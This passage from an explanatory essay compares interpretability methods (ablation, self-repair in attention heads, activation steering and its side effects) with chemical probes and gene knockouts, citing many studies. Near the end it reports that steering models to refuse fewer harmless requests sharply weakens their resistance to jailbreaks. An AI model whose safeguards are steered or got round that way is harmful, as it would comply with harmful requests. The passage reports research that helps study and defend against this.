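where M(x) is the model's normal output on input x, M(x, a) is its output with a inserted, L measures how far apart the two are, and E takes the average over inputs. This constant is the same for every input, so it deletes as much information as zero or the mean would. If zero does more damage, the excess must come from spoofing.

They compared the methods on indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% of the damage that mean ablation did, 18% of the damage from resampling and 11% of the damage from zeros. Most of what the older methods had measured was therefore an off-target effect of the replacement. The figures for optimal ablation slightly understate the damage from removing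 a component, because training fits the constant to the task, so it can carry information about the task as a whole, such as that the answer should be a name.

### How the choice changes a circuit's score

Researchers also use ablation to test a whole circuit. They keep the components in the circuit, ablate all the others and see how much of the behaviour survives. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a current version of the score, called faithfulness:

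faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m measures performance, M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that performs as well as the full model scores 1. The value used to replace ablated components affects both m(C) and m(∅), so the score partly reflects that choice of value.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed how much a circuit's score can depend on the way it is tested. Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small recovered 87% of the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names. They had replaced the outputs of whole heads with mean values, and had treated a head as part of the circuit only at certain positions in the sentence. Miller and colleagues tested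 the same circuit in different ways. Some versions of the test gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit on its own preferred the wrong name. When they ablated individual connections at the specified positions, which was closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, the median score was well over 100%.

Smaller decisions also affected the score. It rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the mean. It also rose when Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each sentence and then averaged the percentages, instead of averaging the margins first. The seven earlier studies they reviewed had each used a different procedure, so nobody could compare their scores directly.

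Two ablation methods can disagree about whether a component belongs in a circuit without either being wrong. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny network that reports what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Zero ablation removes the positions and breaks the network, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing the connection's values with those from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every text, so the connection can be left out. Miller and colleagues likewise suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include whatever makes the model answer with a name, and mean ablation for those who only want to know how it picks the right name.

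Results can still depend on the values that replace the removed components. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a way to train models further so that fewer connections carry a given behaviour. It finds circuits by replacing the values of other connections with values from matched, corrupted prompts. With mean values instead, circuits for a task about Python documentation scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The paper does not claim that its circuits would work with everything else set to zero.

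A high score can also come from an easy test. In early experiments for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were less complete and less satisfying to read. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that a comparison set of heads in a Llama model scored very well on several languages when all the other heads were replaced with zeros, but removing that set reduced accuracy much less than removing the proposed circuit did. The comparison set's good score may have come from redundancy, or from silencing heads that had been interfering, so researchers need to test removal as well as isolation.

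Sometimes the choice of replacement makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, in which a few worked examples lead a model to add one to every sum. Ablating the heads thought to add the one reduced off-by-one answers to 0% and raised ordinary, correct answers to 100%, whether the replacements were zeros, means or values chosen separately for each sum. Because the three replacements have different side effects, their agreement is the same kind of evidence that biologists get from orthogonal probes.

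### The size of an exhaustive search

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads each has 1,024 heads. Testing them one at a time is quick, but there are too many combinations of heads to test every one.

| Heads removed together | Number of ablations | Time at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 523,776 | 6 days |
| 3 | 178,433,024 | 5.7 years |
| 4 | about 45.5 billion | about 1,400 years |
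| Any number | 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | no computer could finish |

More computers would make it feasible to test every triple of heads, but not every subset. Neurons would be harder still, because a language model has far more of them than heads.

This matters more when a network contains interchangeable parts, because single ablations are then not enough. Components A and B, discussed earlier, are an example, since either could produce the output alone. The table compares that arrangement with one in which the output requires both.

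| Experiment | If either A or B is enough | If both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | Output survives | Output disappears |
| Remove B | Output survives | Output disappears |
| Remove both | Output disappears | Output disappears |
| Remove both, then restore A | Output returns | Output stays absent |

A researcher who removed each component in turn would see no effect from removing A or B and might conclude that the network could not perform the function. With four interchangeable copies among 1,024 heads, all 179 million ablations of up to three heads could have no effect. Starting with everything ablated and restoring one component at a time reveals interchangeable parts immediately, but it misses parts that only work together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Chen and colleagues that combines removal with restoration for this reason.

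Real circuits can look a lot like the "either is enough" column. *Circuit Condensation* measured what share of the connections in a circuit for indirect object identification mattered on their own. The median was 0% in ordinary models and 15% in specially trained ones. For seven of the trained circuits, all of which had already seemed small enough, the search could cover every possible subset of connections, and in five of them a smaller subset worked as well.

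Removing every attention head in turn would still not test every function separately. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that heads, like single activations, often respond to several unrelated features. Ablating a head that helps with both names and dates therefore damages the model's handling of both.

### Self-repair

When researchers ablate a component, later components often compensate by changing their output. This effect, called self-repair, makes an important component look unimportant, which is the opposite of the error biologists usually fear from a poorly selective probe.

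Wang and colleagues found that three heads in GPT-2 small, which they called name movers, copy the correct name to the output, and that eight others act as backups when the name movers are removed. Gong and colleagues later measured how well the backups compensate. Removing all three name movers reduced the margin between the right and wrong names by only 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

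McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it prompts that required factual knowledge, such as which sport a certain athlete played, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on 15 other prompts. They expected this ablation to lower the answer's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds straight to that logit. Later layers also use the output, so losing it should lower the logit further. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the direct effect. In one example, they ablated layer 18, and layer 20 contributed much more than before, while other attention layers hardly changed.

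The Hydra effect is named after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, though McGrath and colleagues admit that the comparison is generous. Often only one layer grew in importance, and the compensation was partial. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, might teach the remaining parts to compensate, but this model was trained without it, so dropout cannot explain the effect.

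Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether self-repair also happens on ordinary text. They resampled each attention head of Pythia-1B in turn across a million tokens (words or word fragments) of its training data, and defined

self-repair = change in the correct logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads showed some self-repair, especially in later layers, and the same was true of other models. The amount varied widely between tokens, from close to zero to more than the head's original contribution, in which case ablating the head raised the correct logit. A researcher therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every measured effect by a fixed number.

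Part of self-repair comes from rescaling rather than backup. Before a model calculates its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides its activations by a measure of their overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. How often the divisor falls also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in a smaller Pythia model, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor fell 91% of the time with resampled outputs, 99% with the mean and 100% with zeros.

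Self-repair can also change during training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair for one name-mover head increased steadily as the model received extra training on indirect object identification, and later shifted abruptly. An ablation result may therefore not carry over to a later version of the same model.

### Whether backups switch on or were active already

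In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the supposed backup components were responding to the main component all along, rather than waiting for it to fail. A single ablation can't settle this because it compares only two states, so they changed the main component's activation by degrees.

They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that were otherwise identical, and asked four models whether each statement was true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to various values v and expressed each value as a dose:

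λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the current one. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between its values on the true and false statements, and −1 gives it the other statement's value.

The same formula shows why zero ablation failed in the example about capitals. For a sentence about France, m is 5 and Δ is 4 − 6 = −2, so inserting zero gives a dose of −5, which reverses the signal. For a sentence about Italy, Δ is +2 and the dose is +5, which amplifies the signal and strengthens the correct answer. The researcher intended to remove the signal in both cases.

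A backup that switches on after a failure should contribute nothing until the dose falls far enough, and then its contribution should rise. If it was already active, its contribution should change linearly with the dose. Ahmad and colleagues found the linear pattern. Of 81 later directions they tested, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of these opposed the main neurons. In the normal model, these 52 slightly reduced support for the answer, and their opposition weakened as the main signal did. As the signal faded and then reversed, one neuron in Gemma went from lowering the margin by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between fairly well, although another smooth curve might have done so too.

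Other measurements partly support this account. In GPT-2 small, the eight backups together already contributed 0.57 to the margin before anyone removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads in that circuit, and seven followed the straight-line pattern. But their main experiments cover one task with a one-word answer, and they chose directions associated with words for truth and falsehood. This is too narrow a basis for their claim that self-repair has a single explanation.

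*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides self-repair into three parts: weaker suppression of the answer, larger contributions from the remaining components, and rescaling. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, self-repair came to 0.97 logits, and 0.51 of that came from the remaining components. Weaker suppression therefore doesn't explain all of the self-repair, although this breakdown can't show whether the remaining components were already responding before the ablation. The paper also reports self-repair when some heads' weights were stored at very low precision, which damages the heads without removing them, so self-repair is not just an artefact of inserting zeros.

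Gong and colleagues proved that a researcher who measures only each component's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone may be unable to tell a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method removes a known set of components first, then checks which others have become more important. For 1,024 heads with three already removed, this takes 2,044 runs instead of a search through all the combinations. In GPT-2 small, removing the name mover heads first let the method rank known backups above other heads 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that left the name movers in place. The researcher still needs to know which components to remove first. Across twelve further tests, the method's ranking correlated only weakly with direct measurements of repair, at 0.12 on average.

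Ahmad and colleagues also found that the more closely a later component's input weights lined up with the main neuron's output, the more strongly that component tended to respond. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns measurements of each component by itself, not the connection between two of them.

### False positives

A researcher who tests thousands of components will also find effects that aren't there. Statisticians often call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If no head or pair of heads had any effect, testing 1,024 heads would still give about 51 significant results, and testing all their pairs would give about 26,000.

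*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with a language model with random weights, which could not have learned anything about sentiment. The paper ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model, compared many measurements of its activations with whether each review was positive, and found several statistically significant correlations. These correlations came from observation rather than ablation, but the same statistics apply.

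The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,024 heads, a result would need a p-value below about 0.00005. This prevents nearly all false positives but can miss real effects. A less strict method limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. Ahmad and colleagues set that limit at 5%, so they should expect about three of their 68 directions to be false positives. Another six directions narrowly failed, and some of their effects may be real.

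Significance tests are also less useful when experiments are easy to run. Chance enters an ablation experiment mainly through the choice of prompts, and a researcher can usually add more prompts with little effort. With enough prompts, even a trivial effect becomes significant. Because changing an early component alters most later activations at least slightly, she may find hundreds of heads that pass every correction for multiple comparisons but hardly matter. Effect size is then a better guide to a head's importance than significance.

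Random sets of components are a useful baseline for a circuit of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit outperformed all 100. In *Circuit Condensation*, cutting the connections of a circuit for indirect object identification reduced accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random connections left it at 0.98.

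Random components are fairly easy to beat, because most of them have little to do with the task. For a tougher comparison, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that were at similar depths to the name movers and did about as much damage when removed. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, so their method probably does not simply respond to damage.

Selecting the head with the largest measured effect introduces another error. Out of 1,024 heads, the top one probably ranks first partly by chance, so the effect measured on those prompts overstates its importance. Researchers can correct this by measuring the effect again on new prompts. This requires only more text, whereas a biologist would need more cells and reagents.

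### Deleting a gene

In a knockout, biologists delete or disable a gene. Research on the protein MELK shows what a knockout can settle. Small molecules that inhibit MELK stopped cancer cells from multiplying, and so did RNA interference aimed at it. Partly because of this evidence, the MELK inhibitor OTS167 entered clinical trials.

In *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials*, Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2017) disabled the gene for MELK in cells from breast cancer and six other types of cancer. The cells grew normally. OTS167 still worked against them, so it must have been acting on something other than MELK.

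Knockouts can mislead too, because cells sometimes adapt to the loss of a gene. In *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015) studied the gene *egfl7* in zebrafish. Fish with a disabled copy looked healthy, but when the researchers temporarily reduced the gene's product, the fish developed severe blood vessel defects. The healthy mutants made more of certain other proteins, and some of these could rescue the defective fish.

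Such compensation could in principle explain why cells without MELK kept growing, but not why OTS167 stopped their growth, since they had no MELK for it to block. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that OTS167 works by blocking MELK than against the claim that the cells need MELK to grow.

Removing a protein also differs from inhibiting it. Tumour cells needed one part of the protein SMARCA2, for example, but not the part that the probe blocked. Zero and mean ablation differ in a similar way. Zero ablation removes everything a component supplies, while mean ablation keeps whatever stays constant across the chosen inputs.

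Genetic compensation and self-repair have similar outcomes, but self-repair is much easier to study. A cell adapts over hours or days by changing which genes it uses, and a biologist may see only the cells that survived. A network's weights stay the same during an ablation, so any repair happens within a single run, and the researcher can record all of it. She can also prevent it by holding later components at their pre-ablation values, whereas biologists have no general way to stop the rest of a cell from responding to a knockout. When Gong and colleagues held the eight backups fixed in this way after removing the name movers, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

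The OTS167 experiment is also easy to copy. A researcher who believes that steering works through a particular head can ablate the head and steer again. If the effect persists, it may be off-target, or a backup may have taken over the head's role. To find out which, she can repeat the run with the later heads held at the values they took when she steered the intact model. If the effect disappears, a backup was responsible, and if it remains, the steering was also working through another route.

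## Dose and selectivity when nothing has to bind

Many of the rules for chemical probes exist because a molecule has to reach its target protein and bind to it. In steering, the researcher adds a vector directly to the model's activations, so she doesn't have to check for either step. She still has to decide how much of the vector to add and check what else it changes.

### What binding demands of a molecule

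A molecule drifts through a cell at random and attaches wherever its shape and charge fit well enough. Its affinity for a protein is how tightly it attaches, and a lower K means a higher affinity. The molecule also has to cross the cell's outer membrane, an ability called permeability that GSK-J1 lacked. Cells can pump a molecule back out or break it down, so the concentration around the target may differ considerably from the concentration a biologist adds to the dish.

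Occupancy has a ceiling, because a molecule cannot occupy more than 100% of a protein. This is why selectivity falls as the dose rises. If K₁ is the value of K for the target and K₂ the value for a related protein, the occupancy of the target divided by the occupancy of its relative is

(C + K₂) / (C + K₁)

In the earlier example of a probe that barely passes the 30-fold rule, this ratio falls from almost 30 at very low concentrations to 1.3 at 10 μM.

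### Writing a vector into a layer

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write the intervention as

h′ = h + αnv

The activations h and the dose α are defined as before, but v now has length 1, and n is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer. At α = 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as this average.

The factor n makes doses easier to compare, because activations vary widely in length. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, measured an average length of about 29 in an early layer of Qwen2.5-7B and 126 in an early layer of Gemma-2-9B. A vector of length 30 would be about as long as a typical activation in the first model and about a quarter as long as one in the second.

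Nothing in the formula corresponds to affinity, permeability or occupancy. The researcher can add any direction to any layer, and the layer receives exactly the amount she chose. She can also double that amount, α, as often as she likes, because there are no binding sites to saturate.

If the next layer reads features by taking dot products, a feature whose direction overlaps with v by 1/30 receives 1/30 of the intended change at any dose. Selectivity therefore stays constant as the dose rises, whereas a molecule becomes less selective. The side effect still grows in proportion to the dose, without limit.

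### Delivery without target engagement

A researcher can be certain that a vector reached its layer and still miss the intended target, because the direction may not represent the intended feature, or the network may not use that feature at that point.

Zolfaghari trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. Linear probes distinguished the two versions' activations almost perfectly. Zolfaghari then added the direction between the two versions' average activations to the models trained on correct answers. Wrong answers did not increase steadily with the dose in any of the models. They rose from 53% to 80% in Llama-3.1-8B, but most of the steered answers Zolfaghari inspected from that model were repeated fragments, which the scoring method could not assess properly.

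The direction also failed to separate the two versions reliably when the questions were paraphrased, so it seems to have depended on their wording. But the steering experiment is weak evidence that the direction has no causal role. Even the smallest dose, α = 1, added a vector as large as the activations. The text was already incoherent at that dose, so Zolfaghari draws no causal conclusion from it.

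Yap (2026) provides a cleaner comparison in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, which tested a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 50 tasks where it could search the web, run code or ask the user for help. Linear probes on the same SAE explained 79.5% of the variance in willingness to take risks and 79.2% in eagerness to use tools. Steering with the tool-use probe's direction made the model use tools more. Steering with the risk probe's direction made it ask the user fewer questions, but it took no other action instead. A researcher who judged the two directions only by predictive accuracy would have expected both to work.

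Timing also mattered. Yap's vector for autonomy had a large effect when Yap added it throughout the task, a smaller one when he or she added it only while the model read the prompt, and no detectable effect when it was added only while the model wrote its reply. Yap suggests that this model decides whether to act or ask before it starts writing. These are one researcher's results on one unusual architecture, but they show how a vector added at full strength can still be added too late to have a detectable effect.

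Other failures come from the way researchers find directions. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in a model's activations but not aligned with its output, so steering along the difference between average activations has no effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering is unreliable when the activation differences from individual prompt pairs point in many directions, because their average then represents the behaviour poorly.

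Successful steering doesn't identify the feature either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, treat the effect of a small intervention as approximately αJv, where J is a table of how strongly each activation influences each output score. If some other vector v₀ has no influence on the output, then Jv₀ = 0 and

J(v + v₀) = Jv

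The vectors v and v + v₀ therefore have the same effect, although they point in different directions. In experiments on two models and five traits, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to their steering vectors. This usually changed the trait scores by less than 0.2 standard deviations, their threshold for equivalence. They also compared vectors from two methods. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, the two vectors pointed more than 90 degrees apart (cosine −0.54), yet they produced scores that differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

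That last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because two vectors that both had very little effect would also match. The proof also has a gap in practice, because J changes from prompt to prompt and a vector with no influence on one prompt may have some on another. Despite these objections, a researcher who only observes that a model became more polite can't conclude that she has found its politeness feature.

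### The overlap between random directions

Even a vector that points exactly along the intended feature will change other features, because superposition makes feature directions overlap. To get a sense of the scale, suppose an idealised layer has 4,096 activations and represents 100,000 features, whose directions are random and have length 1. The overlap between two directions is their dot product, which here equals the cosine of the angle between them.

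In 4,096 dimensions, overlaps between random directions average zero and have a typical size of 1/√4,096, or 1/64. Steering one feature by 1 unit therefore changes another by about 1/64 of a unit. This is 64-fold selectivity, well above the 30-fold standard for chemical probes.

But the network has 99,999 other features. Their overlaps approximately follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/64, so an overlap of 1/30 is 2.13 standard deviations from the average. About 3.3% of the features, or about 3,300, are further out than that and fail the 30-fold rule. The largest overlap is probably around 1/14.

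Almost every overlap is tiny, but they add up. Each squared overlap averages 1/4,096, so the sum over 100,000 features is about 24. The square of the intended change is 1, so by this measure the total side effect is about 24 times the intended effect.

Whether this matters depends on how later layers respond to tiny changes. A negative bias can remove weak false readings, as it did in the pentagon. Suppose a feature normally has strength 1 and readings below 0.1 have no effect on later layers. Steering then switches on another feature only if the dose multiplied by the overlap exceeds 0.1.

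| Strength added to the intended feature | Overlap needed to switch on another feature | Other features switched on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | about 70 |
| 3 | 0.033 | about 1,600 |
| 5 | 0.02 | about 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.01 | about 26,000 |

Selectivity falls as the dose rises, as it does for a molecule, but for a different reason. A molecule loses selectivity because it runs out of target to occupy, whereas a vector loses it because a stronger push takes more unrelated features over a threshold. The threshold of 0.1 is an assumption, and even small changes would affect features that were already active, but any threshold produces the same pattern.

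Related features in real models overlap much more than random directions do. *From Stories to Features* (2026) built directions for 1,036 concepts. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, the direction from coldness to warmth had a cosine of 0.943 with the direction from indifference to empathy, and 0.850 with the direction from harm to care. The 30-fold selectivity rule would require a cosine below 0.033. Neighbouring concepts could still be told apart, because their directions differed by more than twice the estimated noise in each. But steering for warmth will also add nearly as much empathy.

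Overlap can also make an intervention look potent. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest dose of each refusal-related SAE direction that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Crowded directions, those with many close neighbours, tended to need smaller doses. The correlation between crowding and dose was −0.546 in the clearest case, a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, but only about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it disappeared in a late layer of Gemma-2-2B.

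Khan and colleagues suggest that steering a crowded direction also moves its neighbours, some of which also encourage refusal. If they are right, a low effective dose is partly a sign of poor selectivity. Chemists value potency in a probe partly because a potent molecule works at doses too low to affect other proteins. Inferring selectivity from a low effective dose would be risky in steering, although Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects.

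### A selectivity panel for steering

Chemists check a molecule's selectivity by testing it against a panel of proteins other than its target. Ong and colleagues built a similar panel for steering from 67 behaviours, such as showing empathy, giving examples, asking for clarification and refusing borderline requests. They measured how steering each behaviour affected all the others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

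For each behaviour, they wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and one suppressing it, and took the average difference in the model's activations between the two as the direction. A direction counted as valid only if steering with it changed that behaviour as intended. In the three models, 52, 52 and 47 directions passed. This is a reasonable minimum test of target engagement, but it tests behaviour and can't show which feature produced it.

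Ong and colleagues estimated each entry of the matrix as follows:

1. They found the widest range of doses at which the model still wrote coherent text.
2. They chose five evenly spaced doses in that range and generated four answers at each dose for each of 96 prompts. The prompts came from six settings, including coding, emotional support and borderline harmful requests.
3. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
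4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores for behaviour j at different doses of behaviour i. The average slope over all the prompts is the entry Mᵢⱼ.
5. They multiplied the slope by the width of the dose range to get the total change in score.

The full matrix required about 128,000 answers per model. After correction for multiple comparisons, 33% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. That comes to between 22 and 33 side effects per steered behaviour.

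Significant side effects were typically modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were large. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards clearer explanations of its policies raised its initiative score by 1.09 points. Steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering for the detection of harmful intent changed only nine.

In a small check, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual dose. Thousands of tiny overlaps, like those in the idealised example, may therefore have little effect on behaviour. The side effects in the matrix more likely come from strong overlaps between related features, or from shared effects later in the network.

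Many of the side effects followed one pattern, which accounted for about 64% of the variance. It ran from short, minimal answers to long ones with examples, explanations and unrequested suggestions. Response length explained at most 19% of the measured effects, so the judge's scores didn't simply reflect length. Yap found a similar concentration in a different model. Five vectors, two of them almost exactly perpendicular, were meant to represent separate traits, but all five mainly affected whether the model acted independently or deferred to the user.

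A chemist's panel measures binding to each protein, but the matrix from Ong and colleagues measures behaviour, which comes at the end of a long chain of causes. A model that becomes more thorough will naturally give more examples, just as blocking the right protein can change many things in a cell. Such a change may follow from the intended effect, in which case it isn't off-target, but a researcher can't tell this from the matrix alone.

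The scores also depend on the judge. A second language model largely agreed with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on the answers both scored. But when one of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement met the team's preset standard for only four. The overall density of side effects seems more trustworthy than any single entry.

A panel can also miss side effects that appear only in conditions it leaves out. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied steering that stops models refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife. They applied five steering methods to four models, designing each method to preserve refusals of harmful requests. When they steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a simple difference of averages, its safety score on ordinary harmful requests fell only from 0.97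 to 0.93. When the same requests came with a jailbreak, text designed to get around the model's safeguards, the score fell from 0.55 to 0.27. Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method.

Goyal and Daumé also reviewed 12 earlier papers on steering methods and benchmarks. Eight had checked whether steering preserved fluency or general ability, two had checked closely related behaviours, and none had checked whether those behaviours held up under unusual prompts. In chemical terms, most of these researchers had checked that the cells were still alive but had not tested the compound on the target's closest relatives.

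### Predicting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues found that the cosine between two directions is a poor predictor of whether they will interfere, though researchers often use it for this. Raw cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours held out of the fit, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%.

One reason is that two behaviours can affect each other in opposite directions. Steering Gemma-3-4B to be thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so no prediction based on cosine alone can get both effects right.

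Researchers sometimes consider a direction safe if it has a low cosine similarity with the refusal direction, but Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that similarity and its actual effect on refusal.

Their own method uses only ordinary, unsteered text. A linear probe rⱼ learns to recognise each behaviour j a few layers after the steering takes place. A matrix W learns to predict the activations at that later layer from those at the steering layer. The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is then

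M̂ᵢⱼ = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

This formula calculates how far the steering vector, once propagated through the network, moves later activations towards each behaviour. It represents the steered behaviour by a steering vector and the affected behaviour by a linear probe, so swapping which behaviour in a pair is steered can reverse the sign of the forecast.

The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for directions whose side effects were withheld from the method. A perfect ordering would score 1. The last row estimates the best score that could be expected given the noise in the measurements.

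| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Forecast from unsteered text | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Steering the model and reading the actual change with the same linear probes | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Limit set by noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast clearly beats cosine but is still far from the limit. Steering the model and measuring the change in its activations hardly helped, so the linear probes seem to be the weak point. They were trained on ordinary text and may be inaccurate on activations that steering has altered.

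Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. But raw cosine got 66% to 75% right on its own strongest predictions, and the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error. Picking the behaviours that usually change most under steering is a better way to find the largest side effects regardless of sign, though it requires earlier measurements to identify those behaviours.

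A forecast is therefore useful for deciding what to test first, though the tests themselves don't take much computing time. By Ong and colleagues' figures, the whole matrix took roughly 180 to 210 hours on a single graphics processor per model, so a researcher with one new direction could measure its side effects directly in a small fraction of that time.

### Finding a usable dose

Ong and colleagues set their dose limits by text quality. They accepted a range of doses only if the steered text was at most 20% more surprising than usual under the unsteered model and was not too repetitive. The largest acceptable dose, α, ranged from 0.008 to 0.06 across behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, from 0.02 to 0.1 in Gemma-3-12B and from 0.3 to 0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. A dose well within the limit for every behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B could therefore exceed every limit in Gemma-3-4B.

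These ranges rule out a general limit like the chemists' 1 μM, even after researchers adjust for the length of the activations. For example, Ong and colleagues steered 26 of the behaviours in Gemma-3-4B at a fixed dose of 0.02 and later found that the limit for three of them was 0.008, so the measured side effects of those three may be inflated.

Increasing the dose within the usable range doesn't always strengthen the intended effect. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why with a simplified language model. For each possible next word z, let M(z) measure how much more likely the word is after the texts that express the target concept than after the comparison texts. In their model, steering with strength α changes the word's original probability p(z) to

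p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / S

where S rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A word becomes more likely as long as its M is above the average for the words that the model currently favours. As α rises, that average rises too, and eventually it overtakes most words.

Suppose a researcher steers the sentence "The morning was" towards cold weather, and the next word can only be "fine" (M = 0), "cold" (M = 1) or "freezing" (M = 2).

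| Strength α | "fine" | "cold" | "freezing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| 1 | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 3 | 7% | 55% | 38% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 16% | 83% |

As steering strength increases, the probability of "cold" rises, peaks and falls, even though it is the kind of word the researcher wanted. At very high strengths, almost all the probability goes to the most extreme word, and the model's output soon stops making sense because it repeats the same few words. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that words outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than words within it, which leaves a range where steering works fairly cleanly. Their proof assumes that every word belongs to one concept and every text contains only one concept, but they report that experiments on eleven language models supported the predictions.

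Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, saw the same rise and fall in Llama 3.1 8B. They steered it towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to imitations of famous scientists. Expression of the trait usually peaked at a low or moderate dose, while coherence and relevance fell steadily. A few traits, mostly formatting ones, benefited from stronger steering.

Yap also found less orderly responses. The model took more independent actions at moderate doses of the autonomy vector, but above a multiplier of 5 it took no actions at all. With the tool-use vector, a multiplier of 2 raised the share of tasks in which the model used no tools from 38% to 58%. At a multiplier of 3, however, the model made more than three times as many tool calls as usual, most of them web searches. A researcher who had tested only the lower dose would have concluded that the vector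 suppressed tool use.

Ong and colleagues avoided the worst of this by staying within their limits, where a straight line described most responses well. They still detected slight curvature for 12% to 23% of the prompts they tested, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

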